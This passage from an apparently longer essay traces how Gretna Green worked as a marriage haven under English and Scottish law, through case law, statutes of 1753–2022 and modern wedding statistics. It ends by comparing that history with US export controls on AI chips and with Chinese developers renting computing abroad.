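### Scottish divorces and inheritance of land

Scottish courts could also grant a divorce for adultery at a time when English law treated marriage as indissoluble. An unhappy English husband therefore had as much reason to go to Scotland as an eloping couple did.

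A man named Lolly, who was domiciled in England and had married there, obtained a divorce from the Court of Session in Edinburgh. He then returned to England and married again while his first wife was alive. An English court convicted him of bigamy, and all the judges agreed that the conviction was right because the Scottish divorce had no effect in England. In *Brook v. Brook*, Lord Campbell, the Lord Chancellor, compared this case with *Warrender v. Warrender*. Sir George Warrender had also married in England, but he was domiciled in Scotland and meant to live there, and the Lords held that a Scottish court could hear his suit for divorce.

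The two men lived under the same two legal systems, so their different outcomes came from domicile. Lolly's conviction is also the best evidence that English recognition of Scottish marriages supported the Gretna trade. English customers had reason to want Scottish divorces as well as Scottish weddings, but relying on a divorce could lead to a criminal trial, while a wedding gave them a secure marriage.

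English courts could accept a Scottish marriage and still deny some of its benefits. *Birtwhistle v. Vardill* (1840), reported on BAILII, an online library of judgments, concerned a man whose parents had married in Scotland several years after his birth. Scots law made him legitimate for every purpose, including the inheritance of land. The House of Lords still refused to let him inherit his father's estate in England, because an heir to English land had to be born after his parents' marriage.

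### *Brook v. Brook*

William Leigh Brook, of Meltham Hall in Yorkshire, married Charlotte Armitage in 1840. They had two children before she died in 1847. In June 1850 he married her sister Emily at a Lutheran church in Wandsbeck, near Altona, which was then under the Danish crown. Danish law allowed a widower to marry his late wife's sister, but English law prohibited it. The couple were only visiting, and both were domiciled in England. He and Emily had three children. In September 1855 Emily died of cholera at Frankfurt. William died of it at Cologne two days later, after making a will that morning in favour of all five children.

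One of the younger children, Charles, then died too. The family went to court over the estate, and the right to inherit depended on whether William and Emily had been married.

Before 1835 the couple would have had some protection, because a church court could annul a man's marriage to his late wife's sister only while both spouses were alive. Lord Lyndhurst's Act of 1835 made all future marriages of this kind void from the start. In 1858 a judge held that the couple's Danish wedding was no more valid than an English one would have been, and the appellants took the case to the House of Lords.

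Lawyers for a couple who had married in Denmark argued that a marriage valid where it took place is valid everywhere, and cited the Gretna cases as proof. They said that if English courts accepted couples who had gone to Scotland to avoid the Act of 1753, the courts should also accept this couple, who had gone to Denmark to avoid a different prohibition.

Campbell agreed with the general rule but distinguished the forms of a marriage from its essentials. The forms were the steps by which people marry, such as banns, licences and ceremonies, and the law of the place of celebration governed them. The essentials included whether the two people could marry each other at all. For these he looked to the law of the country where the couple were domiciled at the time of the wedding and meant to live. If that law declared the marriage void, it was void in that country, even if it was valid under Danish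 law.

Campbell then applied this division to the Gretna cases. The Act of 1753 regulated banns, licences and ceremonies but did not forbid any marriage that had been lawful before, and a couple who followed its procedure would have been validly married. William and Emily Brook could not have married validly in England under any procedure, because Tudor statutes classed their marriage as "contrary to God's law". Campbell said that as a judge he could not consider whether Parliament had been right about God's law. The other three Lords who gave opinions also found the marriage void, and the appeal failed.

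Campbell would still have recognised such a marriage between two Danes who were domiciled in Denmark, married there and later moved to England.

*Brook v. Brook* reduced p, the chance of acceptance at home, to zero for one group of people facing an outright prohibition. With S and V both at 100 and a fare of 2, the right-hand side of the decision rule is 102, so even they gain nothing by going. The Lords left p high for couples who were avoiding a procedure.

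An American court had taken a different view of prohibited marriages. Before 1770 a mixed-race man and a white woman from Massachusetts married in Rhode Island, because Massachusetts banned such marriages, and then returned home. In *Medway v. Needham* (1819), two towns disputed which of them had to support a pauper, which depended on whether the marriage was valid. The Massachusetts court upheld it even if the couple had travelled to evade the law, though it would not have upheld an incestuous marriage. Campbell and Cranworth both thought the decision wrong. Campbell's principle applies equally to good and bad prohibitions, and to a modern reader the Massachusetts decision looks like the better result because the ban the couple escaped was a bad one.

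### How much the exemption clause mattered

Campbell did not blame the clause exempting Scotland for the trade at Gretna. He said he laid no stress on it because it only stated what lawyers would otherwise have inferred. Couples could publish banns or use an English licence only in England, and he said of the Act that "the whole frame of it shows it was only territorial". Cranworth reasoned in the same way about the clause on parental consent.

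Lord St Leonards gave the exemption more weight. He thought Scottish marriages were no fraud on the Act, because the Act itself had excluded Scotland. By his account, Lord Hardwicke had once remarked only that there was an open door in the statute. St Leonards himself added that it "was purposely left open". That is doubtful, because Hardwicke tried in 1755 to end irregular marriage in Scotland and failed.

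The Irish trade is strong evidence for Campbell's view. The Parliament in Dublin passed the Irish Act and had no power over Scotland, so Scotland needed no exemption. Couples still crossed to Portpatrick, and Radcliff upheld a Scottish marriage. An exemption is also not enough to create a haven. Lord Lyndhurst's Act left out Scotland too, but Scots law already prohibited marriage to a late wife's sister, so a couple like the Brooks would have gained nothing by going there.

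The clause exempting Scotland from the Act had one important effect. It made clear that Scots marriage law would stay as it was, although the Parliament at Westminster had the power to change it. If Parliament had imposed the English rules on both countries, the Gretna trade would have closed. English couples could still have sailed to Guernsey or France and relied on the same rule of recognition, though the fare would have been higher. The haven at Gretna depended on a difference between the two countries' laws, an English rule that judged a wedding by the law of the place where it was held, and courts that accepted the result. The exemption clause added little to these conditions.

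### A rule that followed the royal family

In 1772 Parliament passed the Royal Marriages Act, which nobody could avoid by travelling elsewhere to marry. It provided that no descendant of George II "shall be capable of contracting matrimony" without the monarch's consent, and that any marriage without it was void. It exempted only the children of princesses who married into foreign families. If the monarch refused, a descendant over 25 could give notice to the Privy Council and marry after a year, unless both Houses of Parliament objected.

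In April 1793 George III's sixth son, Prince Augustus, married Lady Augusta Murray in Rome before an English clergyman. He did not have his father's consent, which the Royal Marriages Act 1772 required. After the prince died in 1843, the couple's son, Augustus D'Este, claimed the title of Duke of Sussex. D'Este's lawyers argued that an Act of Parliament could not govern a wedding in Rome.

In *The Sussex Peerage Case* (1844) the judges whom the House of Lords consulted assumed that the marriage was otherwise valid but unanimously held it void under the Act, and D'Este did not get the title. Chief Justice Tindal explained that the Act imposed an incapacity on the prince himself, "which he carries with him wherever he goes". Otherwise, he said, a prince could defeat the scheme by "an easy journey, or a voyage of a few hours".

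Lord Brougham, drawing the comparison with Gretna, said that the Act of 1753 was clearly meant to stop minors from marrying without consent, except by banns, but that wealthy families' children had evaded it by making a very short journey. If the Act had used the wording of the royal Act and made minors incapable of marrying, he said, "we should never have heard of *Compton v. Bearcroft*".

The Royal Marriages Act also set severe penalties for anyone who helped at a forbidden wedding, but it provided no way to try people who did so abroad. The judges regarded this as a fault in the penal clause and no reason to limit the rest of the Act. The clergyman in Rome could not be tried, but the House of Lords could still refuse to recognise the marriage in England.

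This kind of rule would have been harder to apply to everyone than to the royal family, which was small and well known. A personal incapacity for all English people under 21 would have applied to them in the colonies and at war abroad, and a foreign husband or wife might have learned years later that the marriage was void. Parliament had reason to prefer a rule tied to English churches, even though couples could avoid it by going to nearby Gretna.

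### London as the haven

French couples could marry in London to escape their own country's rules, as English couples did at Gretna. Valérie Simonin and Léon Mallac lived in Paris and wanted to avoid the French rules on parental consent, so they crossed the Channel and married by licence at St Martin-in-the-Fields. They went back to Paris about two days later and never lived together. Mallac had a French court annul the marriage. Simonin then asked an English court to do the same, but in *Simonin v. Mallac* (1860) Sir Cresswell Cresswell refused, so she was still married in England though single in France.

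English couples could marry in Scotland and return home legally married because the English courts accepted Scottish marriages. A French couple could make a very similar trip to London, but the French courts did not accept the marriage. Lawyers call a marriage that is valid in one country but not in another a "limping marriage". London would therefore have been a poor haven for French couples who meant to live in France.

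### Was parental consent only a form?

Campbell put *Simonin v. Mallac* in the same class as the Gretna cases. He said that French law did not forbid the couple to marry each other, and that they could have married in France with the right procedure. He was right under the articles of the French Code that the English court considered. The Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission explain that these articles required the couple to make a formal request to their parents. If the parents refused, the couple could marry after three months, so the parents could delay the wedding but not prevent it.

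A similar argument supports treating parental consent as a formality under the Act of 1753. The Act did not make minors incapable of marrying, as the Attorney General told the Lords in *Brook v. Brook*, and they could marry by banns without parental consent.

The argument is weaker in the case of a girl of seventeen whose father had refused consent and would certainly object to the banns. She could not marry in England until she was 21 unless she deceived him or he changed his mind, so it is odd to describe his veto as a detail of the ceremony, like the hour of the wedding. The Irish Act is even harder to explain this way because, on its face, it made every marriage by a minor without consent void.

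In *Ruding v. Smith*, Sir William Scott, by then Lord Stowell, considered whom parental consent rules protect. A later judgment on Court Kutchehry, an Indian legal database, quotes his remarks. He imagined that Dutch law had raised the age of majority to forty, and doubted that an English court should undo the marriage of two British subjects to protect the rights of Dutch parents. By the same reasoning, the English rule presumably protected English parents, including those whose daughters married at Gretna.

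The English courts nevertheless continued to treat parental consent as a matter of form, and in *Ogden v. Ogden* (1907) the Court of Appeal went further than *Simonin*. A Frenchman had married an Englishwoman in England without his parents' consent. This time the relevant article of the French Code absolutely prohibited marriage without that consent, and a French court had annulled the marriage. The Court of Appeal still treated the missing consent as a matter of form and the marriage as valid. The two Law Commissions quote a textbook's opinion that no English case on the conflict of laws has been more heavily criticised. Critics thought the court should have asked what the rule did in French law before classifying it.

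Another English rule, from *Sottomayer v. De Barros (No. 2)* (1879), would have produced the same result. Clarkson (1990), in *Marriage in England*, calls it a "notorious 'exception'". If one party is domiciled in England and the wedding takes place there, an English court can ignore an incapacity that exists only under the other party's law. English courts had applied England's prohibitions to the Brooks' marriage in Denmark, but did not apply a French prohibition to a Frenchman who married an Englishwoman in London.

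Scotland now has a statutory test for foreign rules on parental consent. Under section 38 of the *Family Law (Scotland) Act 2006*, such a rule affects someone's capacity to marry in Scotland only if it would make a marriage without consent void whatever its form and wherever in the world it took place. By that standard, consent under the Act of 1753 was a matter of form rather than capacity, since a minor's marriage by banns could be valid without it. Foreign legislators can therefore make their consent rule apply to their young people in Scotland only if they make it apply to them everywhere.

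The old classification was still causing problems in 1921, when an MP named Rendall complained that English minors who had married in Canada without their parents' consent, and had never lived together, could not get the marriages annulled in England (Hansard, 1921). According to the Scottish law firm Harper Macleod, the Marriage and Civil Partnership (Minimum Age) Act 2022 has since ended the requirement of parental consent in England and Wales by raising the minimum age for marriage to 18.

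## How the border trade was closed, and what survived

From 1 July 1940, couples could no longer marry in Scotland by declaration. By then the Gretna trade was already a fraction of its former size, mostly because of an Act of 1856. Popular accounts often say that the trade ended in 1940, but weddings at Gretna later grew to several times their Victorian number.

### England relaxes its own rule

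In 1822 Parliament repealed the clause that made a minor's marriage by licence void without parental consent, and in 1823 it replaced the Marriage Act 1753. Minors still needed consent to get a licence, but a couple who married without it stayed married. Anyone who had lied to get the licence risked losing the property the marriage brought them. From 1837 couples could also marry in a register office without a clergyman, according to *Marriage*, in the University of Glasgow's history of Scottish registration.

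The Gretna trade seems to have grown after these changes, which suggests that it did not depend mainly on runaway heiresses. The parish survey of 1834–45 gave a figure of 300 to 400 weddings a year. According to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, Sir James Graham told the Commons in June 1856 that 1,000 couples had married on the Gretna side of the border the year before, and at least as many on the Berwick and Coldstream side.

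Graham was promoting a bill to stop the trade, so he had a motive to choose a high number. But a petition from the Cumberland magistrates that April also supports a high number. It counted more than 100 weddings at Gretna Green since the start of November and 400 at another place, whose register was in a public house. If the 400 belong to the same months, there were about 500 weddings in under half a year. The magistrates may have been Graham's source, however. Still, a thousand weddings a year would explain how John Murray's toll-house could have had more than the survey gave for the whole parish.

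The relaxation failed to reduce the trade because most customers had little to fear from their parents. Stanley (2022), in *Marriage at Gretna Green*, examined 100 consecutive marriages in the Lang family's registers for 1825–27. In 70 of them, at least one of the couple lived in Cumberland or Westmorland, the English counties nearest Gretna. Another seven couples came from neighbouring border counties, and only 23 came from further away. She estimates that about 16 couples a year in these registers might have been eloping. The sample is small and covers one family of "priests", but it would have to be very unrepresentative for the legend that Gretna mainly served eloping couples to be true.

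One of the hundred was a notorious elopement. In March 1826 Edward Gibbon Wakefield, later known for his part in colonising South Australia, married Ellen Turner, a fifteen-year-old heiress. He went to prison for kidnapping her, and the marriage was annulled. A more typical couple, Alexander McCully and Eleanor Forsythe, married that June. They worked in the Cumbrian cotton industry and had no fortune to protect.

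A couple from Carlisle could walk the ten miles to Gretna, marry and be home the same night. In England they would have had to wait three weeks and pay for banns and a church wedding. Stanley adds that the reforms of the 1820s could require banns in up to three parishes, so the legislation that protected disobedient minors also made ordinary weddings more expensive. Some of the couples she studied may have been Catholics, who would have had to pay for an Anglican wedding as well as their own because a Catholic ceremony had no legal force in England.

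Few couples used register offices at first, even in the north-west, although the offices should have suited these people. Stanley suggests that the Cumbrians already had a simple civil wedding within walking distance. In the decision rule, the saving, S, was only some fees and a few weeks' delay, but the cost of crossing, C, was only a day's walk.

### The Act of 1856

Lord Brougham, a former Lord Chancellor who lived near the border, had introduced bills against the trade in 1835 and 1845. He told the Lords that the 1835 bill had lost support because people thought it was a step towards changing Scots marriage law (Hansard). Brougham tried again in 1856, supported by the magistrates' petition. The Earl of Aberdeen, who had opposed him in 1835, admitted that the trade was an evil but promised to oppose any bill that altered a law to which the Scots were "devotedly attached". Lord Campbell,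 who gave the leading opinion in *Brook v. Brook* five years later, wanted to go further than the magistrates and reform the law for Scottish couples too.

A bill of 1855 had instead proposed penalties for the couples and for the publicans, toll-keepers and others who made a business of marrying them. Its sponsor defended this by pointing out that a Scottish Act of 1698 already allowed courts to fine, imprison or banish people who celebrated such marriages (Hansard). The precedent was awkward for him because the "priests" had worked openly for a century despite the threat of banishment.

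Brougham's bill targeted the marriages rather than the "priests" who performed them. He first included clauses on divorce and legitimacy, intended to end the conflict that had made Lolly a bigamist in England. He withdrew them in May, leaving the bill with one "most important object", protecting the marriage law of England, according to a report in the Nineteenth-Century Serials Edition, an archive of Victorian periodicals.

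The residence test changed as the bill went through Parliament. In June, Graham described a test that would have required both parties to live in Scotland for a fortnight, and the MP for Greenock wanted to require this of only one. The final Act required one party either to have their usual residence in Scotland or to have lived there for the previous 21 days. Scottish couples could still marry by declaration, which met Aberdeen's objection.

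If neither party met the test, their marriage was void in Scots law, and so also in England, because English courts accepted a Scottish marriage only if it was valid in Scotland. Parliament therefore closed the route without changing the recognition rule that had kept it open for a century.

A mill worker from Carlisle could once walk to Gretna and marry within a day, but the new residence requirement meant paying for three weeks of lodgings and losing three weeks' wages. A rich man could more easily afford the stay, but if he was eloping, it gave the woman's father three weeks to find her. The Isle of Man had introduced a residence requirement a century earlier, with a longer wait and the pillory as a punishment for clergymen who broke the law.

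Nobody has produced an annual count of border marriages for the years just after the Act. National Records of Scotland says the numbers "dropped dramatically" after 1857, and its guide, *Irregular border marriage registers*, says the Act "finally put paid" to the practice. The official marriage registers can't be used to measure the fall. According to the University of Glasgow, they recorded fewer than 100 irregular marriages a year in the whole of Scotland between 1855 and 1870. Graham's figures imply about 2,000 on the border in 1855 alone, so nearly all border marriages went unregistered even at the height of the trade.

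The "priests'" own books are better evidence. John Douglas's run to 1862 and Murray's to 1865, so some business continued. But the trade never again came near a thousand weddings a year while marriage by declaration lasted.

### A smithy becomes a marriage house

Gretna's second trade began with a farmer named Mackie, who bought the estate, including a blacksmith's shop, in about 1890. In 1900 he turned the shop into a museum with a room for weddings. He installed an anvil and offered ten shillings to the first couple to marry there, which two tramps earned. These details come from Papers Past's *Marriage Scandal*, a New Zealand newspaper's summary of a report by the Morison Committee, which the government appointed in 1935 to examine Scottish marriage law.

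The committee found no evidence that the old runaway couples had been married by a blacksmith or over an anvil. The couples had married in various houses, and one favourite was a pub with an anvil on its sign. Mackie's son told the committee that the smithy was already a blacksmith's shop when his father bought it, according to Papers Past's *Gretna Green*. The Wanganui Chronicle's *Gretna Green Debunked* (1937) was therefore wrong to say that Mackie had built it for the marriage business. Only its connection with weddings was a late invention. National Records of Scotland's paper on Gretna still repeats the story that the local blacksmith often married couples over the anvil.

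Business picked up in 1916, when munitions factories opened at Gretna. From 1927 Richard Rennison, an English former saddler and ironmonger, conducted the weddings. He worked by day or night and usually charged £1. The witnesses got half a crown each. He asked couples to declare that they were single and that one of them had spent 21 days in Scotland, then gave them a blue certificate and told them to register the marriage at Dumfries. His title on the printed form was "priest", but he said he had lately been crossing the word out.

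The proprietor's books recorded 2,295 marriages at the smithy between 1926 and 1935, or about 230 a year. That is less than a quarter of Graham's figure for 1855, though other houses in Gretna probably married couples too. Rennison agreed that the numbers had risen with press publicity. A valuation court found in 1932 that the business brought in over £2,000 a year. At £1 a wedding, most of that must have come from visitors who paid to see the museum or bought souvenirs.

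The profits attracted a competitor in January 1938, when David Mackintosh, the innkeeper at Gretna Hall, opened a forge a hundred yards away and charged a guinea. According to Papers Past, his first couple were a girl of 16 and a man of 25 from Clacton-on-Sea, at the other end of England, and Mackintosh said it "seemed foolish to turn away good money".

### What the unregistered marriages meant

Only 419 of the smithy's 2,295 marriages were registered, but Scots law didn't require registration. A couple who met the residence rule and went home with their blue certificate were married. The low number of registrations therefore doesn't support the claim by Tom Johnston, a Labour MP, who told the Commons that the unregistered marriages had "only been methods of procuring seduction" (Hansard (1939)).

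Nobody could tell which couples had met the 21-day residence requirement. The smithy's attendant took their word for it and told the committee, "I cannot follow people away, and I am not going to do it." Couples who wanted to register their marriage had to appear before a sheriff, a local judge, so those who had lied had good reason not to register.

One couple who spoke no English did apply to the sheriff's office, but they dropped the application when the clerk said that the attendant would have to come and explain how he had married them. The attendant told the committee that they were Finns who had learned the words of the ceremony during their 21 days in Scotland.

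In a much sadder case, the committee described a young woman from Carlisle whose partner took her through a Gretna wedding without the residence qualification and deserted her when she was about to have his child. She learned only then that she had never been married, and the report says that she lost her sanity. The Act of 1856 had closed the old trade by making visitors' marriages void, so anyone who trusted a partner's false account of where he had been living could turn out not to be married. John Colville, the Scottish Secretary, made this point in 1939 when he called the 21-day rule a possible "stumbling block".

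### Who wanted abolition

By this time Gretna had a very small share of Scotland's irregular marriages. Couples registered 4,007 irregular marriages across Scotland in 1933, while the smithy's registered marriages averaged 42 a year, about one per cent of that total. *Marriage in Scotland* (2018), a guide from the Canadian family history society BIFHSGO, gives 1,023 for Edinburgh in 1930 and a similar number for Glasgow in six months of 1932.

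In these town marriages, the couple signed a declaration in front of witnesses in a solicitor's office, then went to the sheriff the same morning and took an oath. The sheriff then authorised the registrar to record the marriage. Until 1916, couples technically paid a fine for having married irregularly. Scotland had no civil marriage and many churches refused to remarry divorced people, so an irregular marriage was their only way to remarry. By 1914, more than 12 per cent of registered marriages were irregular. Gordon argues in *Irregular Marriage* (2013) that they had in effect become Scotland's civil marriage.

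Parliament abolished the system even though most of its users found it convenient. *Making the Gretna blacksmith redundant* (Dempsey, 2009), a study of the lobbying of the 1920s and 1930s, found two main reasons: the influence of the Church of Scotland, and campaigners' ability to portray Gretna as a scandal, much as supporters of the 1753 Act had done with the Fleet. The Church's memorandum to the Morison Committee called Gretna marriages "a reproach to Scotland" (Papers Past's *Irregular Marriages*), and Johnston said that the government had set up the committee chiefly to stop the selling of marriage at Gretna.

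Solicitors, who stood to lose the town business, objected. One of them, the MP Thomas Cassells, welcomed the end of the anvil weddings but asked why Parliament should punish his whole profession for a few black sheep who advertised for couples in the newspapers. His complaint was self-interested, but he was right that a campaign against one village would change the law for several thousand Scottish couples a year.

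The case for reform extended beyond Gretna because an unregistered marriage was hard to prove anywhere in Scotland, and a widow might need that proof to claim a pension. If someone disputed the marriage, she had to prove it in the Court of Session, Scotland's highest civil court.

### The Act of 1939

The *Marriage (Scotland) Act 1939* introduced civil marriage in a registrar's office and ended marriage by private declaration and marriage by a promise followed by intercourse. The core of the old form survived in the new ceremony. The couple still declared that they accepted each other as husband and wife, but they now did so in front of a registrar and two witnesses, after public notice, and the registrar recorded the marriage. ScotlandsPeople, the official family history service, dates the change to 1 July 1940.

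As Colville explained the bill, each party had to give notice in a district where they had lived for 15 days, and the registrar then published the notice for seven days. The residence requirement was shorter than the 21 days set in 1856, but it applied to both parties, and an official dealt with it before the wedding rather than a court years later. A sheriff could waive the notice in an emergency such as illness.

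The new marriage cost 7s 6d if the couple lived in the same district and 10s if they lived in different ones, compared with 42s or more for the old route through the sheriff. There would also be about five times as many registrars' offices as sheriff courts. Scots who had used irregular marriage as a civil wedding therefore got a cheaper one nearer home, but the change did not help Rennison's customers, who wanted to marry over an anvil at midnight. James Henderson Stewart, an unmarried MP, told the House that he had always looked forward to a midnight dash to Gretna and was sorry to lose the chance.

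The government rejected the committee's proposal to abolish marriage by cohabitation with habit and repute, which was based on years of living together as a recognised couple. Johnston and Cassells had both worried about the families of men killed at work. Cassells described a miner's children who received compensation only because a court accepted that their parents had been married in this way. This last form of irregular marriage survived in Scotland until 2006, but it took too long to establish to be useful to runaway couples.

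### The return of the young couples

Neither Act gave Scottish parents a veto over their children's marriages. An English couple under 21 could still go to Scotland, live there for the required time and marry without consent.

Few people under 21 came from England to marry at Gretna until the mid-1950s. The Scottish Secretary told Parliament in February 1956 that there had been no such marriages from 1943 to 1950, four in 1951, none in 1952 or 1953, 37 in 1954 and 133 in 1955 (Hansard 1956). Officials identified these marriages by the ages and usual addresses in the register, so they would have missed anyone who gave a Scottish address.

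In 1970 England lowered the age for marrying without parental consent from 21 to 18. By the middle of that decade Gretna had fewer than 100 weddings a year, below the number of young English couples who married there in 1955. The change in the law plausibly caused the decline, though proving it would require the figures for the years between. The reforms of 1822–37 had not ended Gretna's trade because most of its customers wanted a quick, cheap wedding. The young couples of the 1950s, however, went there to marry without their parents' consent, and the 1970 change removed that reason for everyone except those aged 16 and 17.

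### Gretna without a legal advantage

Weddings returned to Gretna after the Marriage (Scotland) Act 1977 removed the residence requirement, so visitors only had to give notice. The annual number passed 200 in the late 1970s and 1,000 in the mid-1980s, and reached 5,278 in 2000, more than one in six of all Scottish marriages.

| Period | Weddings a year at Gretna | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1834–45 | 300–400 | Parish survey |
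| 1855 | about 1,000 | Graham's statement to the Commons |
| 1926–35 | about 230 | Books of the smithy only |
| Mid-1970s | under 100 | Official registrations |
| 2000 | 5,278 | Official registrations |
| 2004 | 5,556 | Official registrations |
| 2019 | about 3,400 | 13 per cent of Scottish marriages |

More than 70 per cent of the people who married at Gretna in 2000 lived in England, according to National Records of Scotland's *Report on Marriages at Gretna (Part 2)*. The most popular date was St Valentine's Day. Few of the couples were runaways. The average bride was 33 and the average groom 36, and in more than half of the marriages at least one of the couple had been divorced. Only 4.4 per cent of the weddings involved anyone under 21.

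Scotland's rules on wedding venues also affected the trade. A civil ceremony normally had to take place in a registration office, but a religious one could take place anywhere, including at the anvil in the Old Blacksmith's Shop. Religious weddings at Gretna rose from 28 in 1992 to 2,966 in 2000. National Records of Scotland thinks couples chose religious ceremonies mainly because they wanted a traditional setting.

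The number peaked in 2004 and had fallen to 3,542 by the end of the decade, according to The Irish Times' *Scots becoming increasingly reluctant to tie the knot*. National Records of Scotland's *Marriages and Civil Partnerships* shows that Gretna still accounted for nearly half of the 6,027 Scottish weddings in 2019 in which neither partner lived in Scotland. The weddings helped bring the area nearly £37 million from tourism, according to a council report cited in BBC News' *Gretna maintains wedding capital crown*.

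Almost all of these couples could have married just as validly at home, so S in the decision rule was close to zero. They came anyway because the journey had become part of what they wanted. Gretna had its largest recorded numbers when its legal advantage was nearly gone, so visitor numbers at a former haven are a poor measure of how much law the visitors are avoiding.

### Sixteen and seventeen

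Scotland still had an advantage for people aged 16 and 17, who needed parental consent to marry in England but not in Scotland. In 2000, about 1.2 per cent of Gretna's weddings, or roughly 63, involved someone under 18.

The Marriage and Civil Partnership (Minimum Age) Act 2022, in force since February 2023, raised the minimum marriage age in England and Wales to 18. If someone domiciled there marries at 16 or 17, even in Scotland, England and Wales will not recognise the marriage.

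English courts used to treat a missing parental consent as a defect of form, which a valid Scottish wedding cured. A girl of 17 from Carlisle is now too young to have the capacity to marry, and because capacity depends on domicile, a Scottish wedding no longer makes her marriage valid in England. Lord Brougham said in 1844 that Parliament could have imposed such a rule on all minors. It has now done so for a small group, and a court needs to know only where they were domiciled and when they were born. Scots law now also generally leaves capacity to the law of the person's domicile, so she could not count on the marriage being valid in Scotland either.

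Someone aged 16 or over can still acquire a new domicile by moving to Scotland with the intention of staying permanently. They would then no longer be subject to the English age limit, but moving there is a much bigger step than a weekend trip to Gretna.

Scotland recorded 21 marriages at 16 or 17 in 2023, the year the Act took effect. Gretna alone had about three times as many in 2000, but people were marrying later anyway over those 23 years, so the fall can't be attributed to the Act. The total doesn't show how many of the 21 involved teenagers from England. Even if all of them did, that would be fewer than two a month, so there was no large new traffic of English teenagers that year.

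The Scottish Government consulted in 2025–26 on raising Scotland's minimum age for marriage. If it matched England's, nobody could marry younger by crossing the border, and nobody would need to work out where a 17-year-old was domiciled.

### Four ways to close a haven

Governments and courts used four methods against marriage havens, and each changes a different part of the decision rule.

| Method | Examples | Effect on the decision rule |
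|---|---|---|
| The haven changes its law | Isle of Man 1757; Scotland 1856 and 1939 | Raises the cost of crossing (C), or removes the saving (S) |
| The home territory relaxes its law | England 1822–37 and 1970 | Reduces the saving (S) |
| The home law follows the person | Royal Marriages Act 1772; the Act of 2022 | Removes the saving (S), because the rule still applies abroad |
| The home territory withholds recognition | Lolly's Scottish divorce; the French annulment in *Simonin v. Mallac* | Reduces the chance of acceptance (p) |

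In practice, a law that follows people across the border works only if the home courts also refuse to recognise what they do there, because England cannot send anyone to stop a wedding in Scotland. But courts can refuse recognition without such a law, as the English judges did with Lolly's divorce.

Changing the law in Scotland, the haven, had the greatest effect on the Gretna trade but was also the hardest change to obtain. Although Westminster made the law for both countries, Brougham's Act came 21 years after his first bill, and it passed only after he left Scottish couples out of it. The Scottish Parliament now makes Scotland's marriage law, so when England and Wales raised their minimum marriage age in 2022, they could not count on Scotland to do the same. They relied instead on rules about domicile and recognition, which they controlled.

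## US chip export controls and computing rented abroad

The United States can attach conditions to the chips that Malaysia buys, although it cannot change Malaysian law. Since October 2022 it has used export controls to keep the most advanced AI chips out of China, and some Chinese developers have responded by renting the same chips in other countries. Until November 2026 renting abroad was the closest thing in AI to the Gretna trade, because a developer could lawfully do abroad what it couldn't do at home and return with the result.

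Unlike the English couples, who were avoiding their own country's law, Chinese developers were avoiding American law. China had no reason to reject a model on the grounds that its developer had found a way round an American rule.

### How American law follows a chip

The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the US Commerce Department, runs the controls. They would miss most advanced AI chips if they applied only to goods leaving the United States. The American company Nvidia leads the market in designing these chips, but the Taiwanese company TSMC dominates their manufacture, according to Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins in *Compute North vs. Compute South*.

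The United States controls these chips through the foreign direct product rule, which applies US export controls to an item made abroad if its maker used certain American technology, software or equipment. The Bureau of Industry and Security extended the rule in December 2024 in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024).

The controls still apply to a chip after its first sale. They cover re-exports from one foreign country to another and in-country transfers, in which a chip gets a new user or use without leaving the country. A dealer in Singapore who sends an advanced chip to China therefore needs an American licence, even if neither the dealer nor the chip has ever been in the United States. Similarly, in the *Sussex Peerage Case*, Prince Augustus's incapacity to marry still applied when he was in Rome.

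The controls also depend on who the buyer is. Even before the latest rule, an exporter needed a licence to supply advanced chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent company in Macau or "Country Group D:5". These are countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia, Iran and Cuba. A Chinese company could not avoid the control by having its Singapore subsidiary buy the chips.

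Companies also looked for ways round the controls that did not rely on foreign territory. Nvidia designed two less capable chips for China, the A800 and H800, to stay within the technical limits. The United States soon extended the controls to cover them.

### Why renting a chip was not exporting it

A developer in Shanghai can rent chips in Malaysia and use them remotely, without the chips being moved. Wiley (2026), in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, traces the legal treatment of this arrangement to a January 2009 advisory opinion. In it, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) concluded that supplying computing capacity over a network was not subject to its export regulations. The bureau confirmed this in 2014.

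The bureau took a similar view of software. A company could let foreigners use a program on an American server without exporting it, provided they couldn't download the program and received no code, licence key or controlled technology.

The opinion made sense when the main concern was that someone might take a machine apart, copy it or put it in a weapon, none of which a remote user can do. But an AI developer needs only the chips' calculations, and renting chips over a network provides those almost as well as owning them.

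The controls depended on the chip's location and where its buyer was headquartered, regardless of who rented it remotely. A Chinese company could not buy the chips for its own data centre in Malaysia, but a Malaysian company could buy them and rent them to the Chinese company.

In May 2025 the bureau warned that a supplier might need a licence if it knew that a data centre would train models for a Chinese company and that the models would be used in military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. Training models for ordinary commercial use was still lawful.

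### The AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, his administration announced a much broader scheme. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, required a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world (Kelley Drye, *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking*). The rule made exceptions by territory, so a country could escape the requirement only if the United States chose to exempt it.

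Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export* sets out three groups of countries. Eighteen allies, including Britain, Japan, South Korea and Canada, were largely exempt. China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and other adversaries could not get the chips. About 120 other countries, including Malaysia, Singapore and Indonesia, could import them up to a cap.

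The cap for ordinary buyers was roughly 50,000 advanced chips per country from 2025 to 2027. A buyer could order up to about 1,700 chips a year without using any of its country's quota. A company that passed a security review could install up to about 320,000 chips in one country by the end of 2027.

The largest cloud companies from the United States and allied countries could apply for a general approval instead of asking permission for each data centre. Approved companies had to keep at least 75 per cent of their AI computing power in the United States and the eighteen allied countries, and could put no more than 7 per cent in any one country in the middle group. American companies also had to keep at least 50 per cent in the United States.

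An American company with a million identical chips would have to keep at least 500,000 in the United States, and at least 750,000 in the United States and its allies together. It could place up to 250,000 in the middle group, with no more than 70,000 in Malaysia or any other single country. To use its full allowance, the company would need data centres in at least four of these countries.

These limits would have applied whoever the company's customers were. The Diffusion Rule restricted how much computing power could build up in any one potential haven, so it relied less on checking the customers of foreign data centres, which is difficult.

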